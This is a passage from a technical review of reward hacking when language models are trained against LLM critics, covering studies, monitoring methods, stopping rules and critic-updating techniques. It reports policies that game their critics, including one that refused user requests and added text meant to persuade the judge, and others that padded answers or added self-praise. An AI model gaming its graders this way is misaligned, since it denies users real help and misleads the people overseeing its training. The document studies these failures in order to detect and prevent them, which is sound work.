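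The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, normally without a KL penalty. The reward was the probability-weighted average of the critic's possible scores. During training, the critic and the gold judge each scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

#### Critics that scored directly

Most policies trained with the direct-scoring critics eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their critic. The gold judge's scores peaked and then fell, and by the end every one of these policies showed severe reward hacking. With larger critics, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, as they did with larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' work.

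A KL penalty didn't help. The team tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter critic and the Llama policy, and saw similar exploitation each time.

#### Critics that reasoned first

With reasoning critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again earned nearly the maximum from the critic, but this time the gold judge's scores rose too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (A reasoning critic with 1.7 billion parameters did worse: the gold scores declined during training, though less severely than with the direct-scoring critic of the same size.)

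The runs with the larger reasoning critics succeeded by the usual test. The team then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter critic and found that it consistently refused the user's request and added text meant to persuade the judge that the refusal was correct.

The gold judge's prompt already included a warning about adversarial text, because the team had seen similar behaviour in preliminary runs. The team rewrote the prompt several times and added rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

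The outputs also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark on which an LLM compares a model's response with one from a baseline model. The judge here was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. These are the scores in per cent, adjusted for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a reasoning critic that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
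| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a reasoning critic that scores single responses | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The second row comes from a smaller experiment in which the critic compared responses in pairs, and each response's reward was the share of its group that it beat. The resulting policy also relied on adversarial text, and it came close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark. Without the style adjustment, it scored 99.2% and 97.2% on the two parts, higher than any other model in the comparison.

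The method did not work equally well for every policy. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to the difference in starting model.

#### Which critics produced high gold scores

The team varied how it trained the critics to find out why some led to high gold scores. In the next table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, measured on a fixed test set. A value of 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

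| Critic | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
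| Reasoning, 8B, imitates brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitates medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning on average |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitates full reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | High |

Agreement with the gold judge on the fixed test set predicted training results poorly. The 14B critic with rubrics had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning critic, but only the policies trained with the 4B critic ended with high gold scores. The two 4B reasoning critics differed by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite results.

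Having the critic reason before scoring wasn't enough either. The critics trained only by reinforcement learning also did this, but they had never seen the gold judge's reasoning. Training a model against an untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning critic improved its gold scores only slightly, although the scores the critic gave rose quickly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning critics are more effective, in the sense that they produce policies the gold judge scores highly, provided that the critics learn from the gold judge's reasoning and reason at sufficient length. At least one of those policies earned its high scores by deceiving the gold judge. An equally good explanation of the results is that a critic that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so text that fools the critic is more likely to fool the gold judge. Imitation would then raise Cov(e′, r) in the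 formula above.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every measure of quality relied on LLM judges. Some of the slow improvement in the first several hundred steps may have been real. But the later results show that agreement between the training critic and a stronger judge doesn't prove that the outputs are good. A third judge from outside the training setup also rated bad outputs highly. Reading a sample of the outputs revealed the problem.

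*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that judges with access to good reference answers train better policies, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct scoring 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard. There is no particular reason to suspect reward hacking here, but both benchmarks also use LLM judges, so the scores would be more convincing if people checked the answers too.

### Rubric grading in medicine and science

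*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rising rubric score can mislead. The critic may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. A more accurate critic can fix only the first problem.

A team at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the critic gave a yes/no verdict on every criterion. With 16 responses per prompt and five passes through the data, the critic graded about a million responses in a medical run.

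The gold label came from a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the critic, so any difference between the panel's scores and the critic's came from the models doing the grading.

Before training, the critic GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science, while the critic GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both. GPT-4o-mini was also more lenient. In science, 19.8% of all its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

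#### When the critic misapplies the rubric

To measure exploitation, the team looked at the criteria that the critic had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and all three judges reject criteria with a total weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

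| Critic | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, the panel unanimously rejected most of the newly credited criteria by the end of training. Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the panel gave those policies higher scores overall.

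Answers and verdicts vary from one check to the next, so some criteria gain and lose credit by chance. A newly credited criterion therefore isn't always something the policy has just learned to meet. As real improvement slows, these chance gains could make up more of the new credit and push up the rate.

The panel's scores are therefore a useful second measure. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, they rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. So the weaker critic did improve the policy by the panel's standards, and most of that improvement survived. The critic's own scores kept rising and gave no sign that progress had stopped. (The team also found a signal in the policy's own output probabilities that detected the stall without using the panel.)

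The HealthBench scores show a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 graded the answers:

| Training step | Policy trained with GPT-4o-mini | Policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weaker critic peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The team wrote that the loss was 25%, but the scores it listed give 19%.) The policy trained with the stronger critic kept nearly all of its gain.

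#### Recurring errors

The team collected 53,447 cases where the critic credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types.

In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the critic credited something the answer never stated, either by inferring it from the context or by overlooking a missing reason or qualification. In the remaining 29%, the critic accepted a related concept or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

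One criterion in the dataset requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution, or thinner blood. An answer that mentions only the increase in plasma volume meets part of the criterion. An answer that discusses blood changes in pregnancy only in general terms is on topic but doesn't make the claim.

The critic's most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, even though the grading instructions required both. This supports the advice in *Chasing the Tail* to test one thing per criterion, but the team didn't train a policy on simplified rubrics to see whether exploitation fell.

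GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. In these runs, the policy seems to have exploited the same few weaknesses more and more.

#### How far to trust the panel

The team also compared the judges with medical and science experts, using roughly 3,200 expert verdicts in each field on answers from older GPT-4 models. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. A perfect score is 100.

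| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, unanimous verdicts | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel matched the experts better than GPT-4o-mini did, which supports using the panel to judge that critic. But GPT-OSS-120B matched them about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejects something GPT-OSS-120B credited, this comparison gives little reason to assume the panel is right. Some of the 15–28% exploitation rate for GPT-OSS-120B could therefore come from the panel's mistakes.

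Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound, because all three judges must reject a criterion before it counts toward the rate. That makes sense if the judges err independently, but before training, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of verdicts. This agreement could mean that the judges are accurate, or that they share some errors.

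#### When the rubric leaves something out

The team then had the three panel models compare the original policy with the final policy from the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

These verdicts conflicted on many of the same prompts. Taking the majority verdict and excluding ties left 432 prompts. On 304 of them (70%), the judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original policy when they did not.

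Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' total weight was for including a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of safety disclaimer criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

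Longer answers gave the policy more chances to make incorrect claims. Among answers to the same prompts at different points in training, those that met more inclusion criteria also tended to contain more factual claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The inclusion score was almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). This suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims, although these are only correlations.

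Overall quality fell less when the critic was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the critic and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without rubrics.

The judges' instructions may account for part of this result, because they emphasised factual correctness and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter answer with none. The correctness scale also counted errors regardless of length, so an answer twice as long with the same error rate would score lower. No doctors compared the answers, and some patients might prefer a longer answer that covers more. However, LLM judges usually favour longer responses, and all three judges preferred the shorter ones here.

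The gap between the two kinds of verdict was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench puts more weight on avoiding errors, but the smaller gap doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would help, because the policy had trained on the same rubrics in both cases. To test that, the team would have to train again with more penalties. The team ran each configuration only once, so some differences between critics could be due to chance.

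Leaving information out of the critic's input can have a similar effect. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on more humanlike conversation, a reward model that scored naturalness without the conversation's context did reasonably well when tested alone. Training with it led to severe reward hacking, in which the policy produced natural-sounding language but ignored logical consistency. Only the version given the context was usable for training.

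### Why the same judge gave different results

Both of the larger studies used GPT-OSS-120B to score answers. In the Meta and Yale study, it gave high scores to refusals that included adversarial text. In the Scale AI study, policies trained directly on its scores wrote longer and less accurate answers, but its scores stayed close to the panel's and the HealthBench results improved.

The form of grading may explain some of the difference. The Meta and Yale judge gave a single score for overall quality, so one mistake about what the user was allowed to ask could change the whole score. The Scale AI judge checked specific claims one at a time, and a refusal would fail most of those checks. The Meta and Yale runs in which rubrics didn't help are only weak evidence against this explanation, because those critics still gave one overall score and didn't reason before scoring.

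The length of training could also matter. The gold scores at Meta and Yale began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while the main medical runs at Scale AI ended around step 475. Scale AI also used a KL penalty, though the Meta and Yale results suggest the penalty made little difference. Training the same policy against GPT-OSS-120B for well over 1,000 steps, once with an overall score and once with separate criteria, would show how much protection the criteria provide.

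## Detecting reward misalignment during training

A developer who trains a policy on a fixed critic's scores needs to check the current policy's outputs regularly, using something other than the critic to judge them. Re-scoring a saved set of outputs, as in the drift measure from Shan and Shao's survey, doesn't provide this check.

### The monitoring procedure

Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts, labels the starting policy's answers to them and records the critic's scores as a baseline. Then, every 10 to 25 training steps, the developer should:

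1. Sample new answers to these prompts from the current policy, with the same settings as in training.
2. Score the answers with the critic, using the training prompt and rubric.
3. Label the answers without showing the labeller the critic's scores. The labels can come from an answer key, as in Zhou's hidden-answer audit, or from people or a panel of judges if the task is open-ended.
4. Compare the measurements below with the baseline.
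5. Read some of the highest-scoring answers.

| Measurement | How to compute it | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reward | Average critic score | One critic call per answer | Rises with the critic's errors as well as with quality |
| Gold score | Share of answers labelled correct, or average trusted grade | The labels, usually the largest cost | Errors that the labeller and the critic share |
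| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers that the critic accepts | No extra labels | Very noisy when few answers are wrong |
| Calibration | Average score compared with the share correct, within bands of similar scores | No extra labels, but each band needs enough of them | Penalises a uniform bias that GRPO would cancel out, and only suits scores meant as probabilities |
| Length | Average tokens per answer, and the share cut off at the limit | Almost nothing | Exploits that leave length unchanged |
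| Distance from the starting policy | KL divergence, estimated on sampled answers | One extra pass through the starting model | Whether the change is good or bad |

No single KL value marks the start of exploitation in every run. In Wang's runs on school mathematics, the smaller policy began exploiting Qwen2.5-3B at a KL of 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). The larger policy began exploiting Qwen2.5-7B at 13.5 to 15.8 nats.

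Average length can also look normal when the critic has a serious weakness. With Qwen3-0.6B as the critic, the wrong answers it accepted averaged 186 tokens and those it rejected averaged 183, yet it accepted 97% of wrong answers cut off by the 256-token limit. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weaker critic, but also 2.8 times as long with the stronger one. A jump in length is therefore a good reason to read the answers, but it doesn't by itself show that the critic has failed.

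The gold label needs checking too. In the runs with Qwen3-0.6B, the policy put a "####" marker before its final answer in most samples up to step 50, then almost entirely stopped. A program that accepted only marked answers would have recorded a false collapse in accuracy. Wang's program avoided this by taking the last number as the answer when the marker was missing.

### Why new prompts don't reveal exploitation

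Developers often hold some prompts out of training and score the policy's answers to them with the same critic. This catches overfitting to the prompts. If the policy has memorised good answers to the training prompts, its reward will rise on those prompts but not on the held-out ones.

A trick that fools the critic usually works on new questions too. In Wang's study, the critic's acceptance rate rose on held-out problems without a matching rise in accuracy. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the critic's reward on held-out prompts peaked at the last or second-to-last checkpoint. With the weaker critic, the judge panel's scores had peaked much earlier. Testing on new prompts therefore also requires new labels, to check whether the reward still tracks quality.

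### How many labels to collect

Suppose the policy's true accuracy is p and the developer labels n answers to different prompts. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At 60% accuracy and 200 labels, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the measurement is accurate to about 7 points either way. Two checkpoints each have their own error, which makes the standard error of the difference √2 times as large. A difference has to reach about 10 points to stand out.

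| Labels per checkpoint | Margin for one checkpoint | Difference that stands out | True fall with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±7 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | 6 points | 9 points |

The last column matters because measurements will understate a true fall of 10 points about half the time. A developer with 200 labels per checkpoint can detect a collapse but will often miss a slow decline.

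Reusing the same prompts at each checkpoint makes changes easier to detect, because hard prompts then affect both measurements equally. If 20% of the answers change between right and wrong, a difference of about 6 points can be distinguished from noise with 200 prompts. Sampling many answers to each prompt helps much less than using more prompts. With eight answers to each of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, 200 labels carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. Miller (2024) recommends statistical methods of this kind for language model evaluations in general in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

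The false-positive rate is harder to measure because it is calculated only from wrong answers. At 60% accuracy, 200 labels include about 80 wrong answers, so a false-positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If accuracy rises to 90%, only about 20 wrong answers remain and the margin doubles to 18 points. The developer can then pool labels from neighbouring checkpoints or label extra answers that the critic accepted. These extra answers are not a random sample, so the developer has to weight them when estimating accuracy.

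Choosing the best-scoring of many checkpoints also tends to overstate the policy's accuracy. If true accuracy stays at 60% and the developer labels 200 new answers at each of 20 checkpoints, the highest measured accuracy will be 6 to 7 points too high on average. One of Wang's runs appeared to gain 8.5 points at one checkpoint, but the average gain across the four runs with that critic and policy never exceeded 3 points. Before keeping the best-scoring checkpoint, the developer should label its answers to a new set of prompts.

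### Reading the curves

| Critic reward | Gold score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat | Inspect |
| Rising | Falling | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |

**A rise in both the critic's score and the gold score** is the best sign that the policy is improving, provided that the gold label is reliable. Reading the answers is still worthwhile, because the policy in the Meta and Yale study got high scores from both its critic and the gold judge by writing refusals and text aimed at the judge.

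If the reward rises while the gold score stays flat, the policy may be exploiting the critic, improving too slowly to show up in the sample, or, as in Wang's runs, just giving its most likely answers more consistently. To distinguish these explanations, the developer can label more answers, test the policy with and without random sampling, and check whether the critic's false-positive rate has risen.

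A higher false-positive rate doesn't always mean that training should end. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, accuracy on the training samples peaked after exploitation passed the onset threshold. The reward was therefore still helping in those runs after exploitation began, although much of the rise in accuracy was only more consistent sampling.

If the critic's reward rises while the gold score falls by more than the noise, the developer should stop training and go back to the checkpoint with the best confirmed gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training on a fixed reward model often ends with the reward rising and the gold score falling. Restarting from the earlier checkpoint with the same critic would probably lead to the same decline.

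### Stopping rules

A written rule for when to stop training removes the temptation to wait for one more good result. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping after two consecutive falls in an independent evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint so far. They tested this on simulated training curves, normally running the evaluation after every 15% of training. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then dropped. In the rest, it rose throughout.

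With the default settings, the rule stopped 99% of the failing runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. It did worse as the evaluation became noisier:

| Standard deviation of the noise (points) | Failing runs stopped (%) | Healthy runs stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 97.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 88.9 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 69.6 | 14.0 |

The 200-label example has a standard error of 3.5 points, so its noise would fall between the second and third rows.

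Requiring more falls makes the rule slower to stop a run. In a simulation of 200 runs, the rule stopped 127 when it required one fall, 93 when it required two, 57 when it required three and only 2 when it required four. Quality peaked past the halfway point, which left most runs too little time for four falls. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% for checks at 15% intervals and under 1% at 30% intervals.

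The low false-alarm rate depends heavily on the healthy runs improving throughout, and many real runs level off. If the true score is flat and each check has independent noise, three successive measured scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, one of which is two falls in a row. Over ten checks, the chance of this happening at least once is about 77%. Stopping a run that has levelled off may do little harm, but the alarm does not prove exploitation. A safer rule is for two falls to trigger a new comparison between the current and best checkpoints, with perhaps 500 new labels for each, and to stop the run if that comparison confirms the decline.

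Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that stopped training when the training loss plateaued. It stopped only 38% of the failing runs and 25% of the healthy ones, largely because the simulation made the loss level off at similar points in both kinds of run.

Stopping training cautiously can also sacrifice reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a conservative stopping rule on simulated decision problems without language models. The rule prevented over-optimisation in every case but gave up 10% to 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment.

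### CHERRL: dating the start of hacking

To test a detector, researchers need to know when hacking started, and in an ordinary run nobody knows this exactly. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues released CHERRL, a training environment that plants a known bias in a rubric critic. The reward is

r = c + 0.5b

where c is an LLM judge's ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature, and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a friendly or blessing tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The team trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts, with one feature per run.

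Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The team dated its onset to the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the range from the earliest result to the latest.

Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. In the first 60 steps, the features that policies exploited late in training tended to appear less often in good answers than in poor ones, so ordinary learning did little to increase their use. In both self-praise runs, hacking began after step 450, so a run that shows no hacking at step 400 still needs monitoring. Hacking could spread quickly once it started. In one medical run, the share of answers with the planted words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, and a developer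 checking every 50 steps could have missed the whole rise.

General benchmarks sometimes did not show the damage. The self-praise policy trained on instruction-following prompts scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judges the answers, the self-praise policy scored higher than the unbiased one, 10.5 to 8.5.

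#### How well the detectors worked

The team also built an LLM agent to find the onset from training logs. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate values of c and b. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut might be, counted how often it appeared at several training steps, and then searched more closely around the point where it started to spread. A person could follow the same procedure.

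The table compares the agent running on Qwen3.5-plus with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on an Opus model. The simple monitor used Qwen3.5-plus to inspect three examples at each of 16 steps, one step at a time. It could read the reasoning traces but not the scores.

| Planted feature and task | Reference onset (range) | CHERRL agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
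| Tone, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | No alarm |
| Words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | No alarm |
| Words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | No alarm |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The CHERRL agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the format run, where hacking emerged gradually and the agent's estimate still fell within the range. The agent cost about 5 cents per log, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code and well under a cent for the simple monitor. Giving the simple monitor the scores didn't help; it still missed three runs.

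These results show that an agent can date known hacking fairly accurately from completed logs. They don't show how early it would raise an alarm during training, because it could compare the start of training with the end. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because all six test runs contained hacking. Testing the agent on the two runs without hacking would have given a first estimate.

The agent was more reliable at estimating when a shortcut began than at explaining what it was. In the medical tone run, its estimate was within seven steps of the onset, but it described the shortcut as padding with commentary about the answer, when the planted feature was a friendly tone. The planted features also leave visible patterns in the text, whereas a fluent solution with one wrong sum, like many that fooled Wang's critics, contains no repeated phrase to count.

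### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measurement that needs no judge or gold labels. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. At each checkpoint, the policy reads the prompt x and the rubric C and writes ten answers. The developer then computes the probability that the same policy gives each answer y with the rubric and without it:

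Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)] / (number of tokens in y)

Here π is the current policy. Suppose its typical token probability in an answer is 0.60 with the rubric and 0.48 without it. The gap Δ is then log(0.48/0.60), or −0.22. If the probability without the rubric rises to 0.57 while the probability with it stays at 0.60, the gap shrinks to −0.05. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it. −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

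In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the judge panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and level off will often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence that the gap tracks the score. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It then levelled off or widened again with the weaker critic, but kept closing with the stronger one. A plausible explanation is that text written to exploit the weaker critic's mistakes differs from text written only to meet the rubric.

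The medical runs with the weaker critic gave similar results for larger policies:

| Policy size | Step with the smallest gap | Step with the highest panel score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion parameters | 325 | 400 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score (out of 100), while choosing the one with the highest critic reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81. The possible benefit of using the gap was small because the panel's scores didn't fall far in these runs.

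The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. In both runs with the weaker critic, however, the panel's average score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the closing gap either, because length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

Computing the gap for the team's 300 evaluation prompts requires generating 3,000 new answers per checkpoint and having the policy score each one twice. This avoids paying for a panel, but it requires access to the policy's token probabilities and a rubric for every prompt. The evidence is also limited to one run per configuration, all with Qwen2.5 policies.

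The gap can't detect anything the rubric leaves out, because its target is the policy's own attempt to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger critic, the gap kept closing throughout training, even though judges working without the rubric mostly preferred the original policy's answers. A developer using the gap still needs some labels from people or judges who haven't seen the rubric.

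## Keeping the critic reliable while the policy trains

Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't repair a critic that the policy has learned to exploit. Calibration and yes/no rewards helped in some of the runs described above, but they also leave the critic's judgment unchanged. Stronger remedies change the critic's weights, its rubric, or the evidence it sees before giving a verdict, or they limit how far the policy can move.

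### Updating the critic's weights

#### Learning from its own rankings

The easiest training data to get for a critic is its own scores. Huang and colleagues train on these scores in R2M, a method for scalar reward models. An ordinary reward model receives only the text of a response. R2M also gives it the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the network that the policy uses to predict its next token. These may reveal changes in the policy that the text doesn't show.

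Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the program stores the hidden states.
2. The reward model scores each response. It relies on the text alone at first and gives the hidden states more weight as training proceeds.
3. The scores update the policy.
4. The reward model rescores the responses using the updated policy's hidden states. It then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring response in each group, to widen the gap between them.

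The loss in the last part is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the higher and lower scores and σ is the logistic function. A second loss term encourages one response to stand out from the rest of its group. The update changes only the final scoring layer and the small component that reads the hidden states, so it adds little computation to training.

The table shows results with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The chat figures are win rates adjusted for length.

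| Reward model | Chat, Llama-3-8B (%) | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings, no hidden states | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating the reward model on its own rankings, without the hidden states, improved the chat result but lowered the summary result by more than eight points. R2M beat the frozen reward model on both tasks. When the team replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat result fell to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to supply useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% for the frozen version to 78.6% for the one trained alongside Llama.

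R2M needs no new labels, but this is also its main risk, because if an exploit has the highest score in its group, the update trains the reward model to score it even higher relative to the others. Huang and colleagues note that R2M scores the policy's responses higher than the frozen model does, and take this as a sign of well-calibrated rewards. A change in the scorer could produce the same rise even if the responses had not improved.

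The theoretical argument for R2M has a similar limit. R2M shrinks the constant term in the upper bound on misalignment but doesn't change the term that grows with policy drift, so the bound gives no reason to expect misalignment to grow more slowly. The experiments covered chat and summarization, so they don't show how well R2M would work on reasoning tasks.

#### Learning from an answer key

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the critic using known answers. Its critic, VerifyRM, is a classifier that takes a mathematics problem, its reference answer and the policy's response as input.

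The rule-based checker Math-Verify compares responses with a reference answer. On a set of graded responses, it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often failed to extract answers in unfamiliar formats, but 96% of the responses it accepted were correct. Cooper therefore uses rule-based checking to find correct examples and VerifyRM to assign rewards.

At each step, GRPO first updates the policy using scores from the critic, VerifyRM. An assistant LLM then takes a response that passes the rule-based answer check and rewrites it so that the reasoning ends in a wrong answer. Once the check confirms that the new answer is wrong, VerifyRM is trained to score the original above the rewrite. The critic therefore keeps training on examples in the policy's current style, without hand labeling.

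Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduced reward hacking and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy by 0.54%. That accuracy gain is small, so avoiding a collapse late in training would be the stronger reason to use Cooper.

Cooper skips the critic's update on any problem where all of the policy's attempts fail, because there is no correct response for the assistant to rewrite into a wrong one. These are the hardest problems, where the critic's errors matter most. The wrong examples also all come from the assistant, so VerifyRM might learn to recognise the assistant's edits without learning to reject the wrong answers that the policy itself writes.

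#### One model in both roles

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model as both policy and critic. For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses and scores them together in a single prompt, and GRPO uses those scores as rewards. The same run also includes reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, and preference data, in which the model has to rank responses that already have a trusted ranking.

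The reward for the ranking task is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four responses make six pairs. If the model orders five correctly and one incorrectly, τ is 4/6, or 0.67. The reward is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a fully reversed one. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on ranking and reasoning, so that it has some skill as a judge before it starts scoring itself.

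Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with a separate critic. On AIME mathematics problems, the scores were 16.46 and 12.08, respectively.

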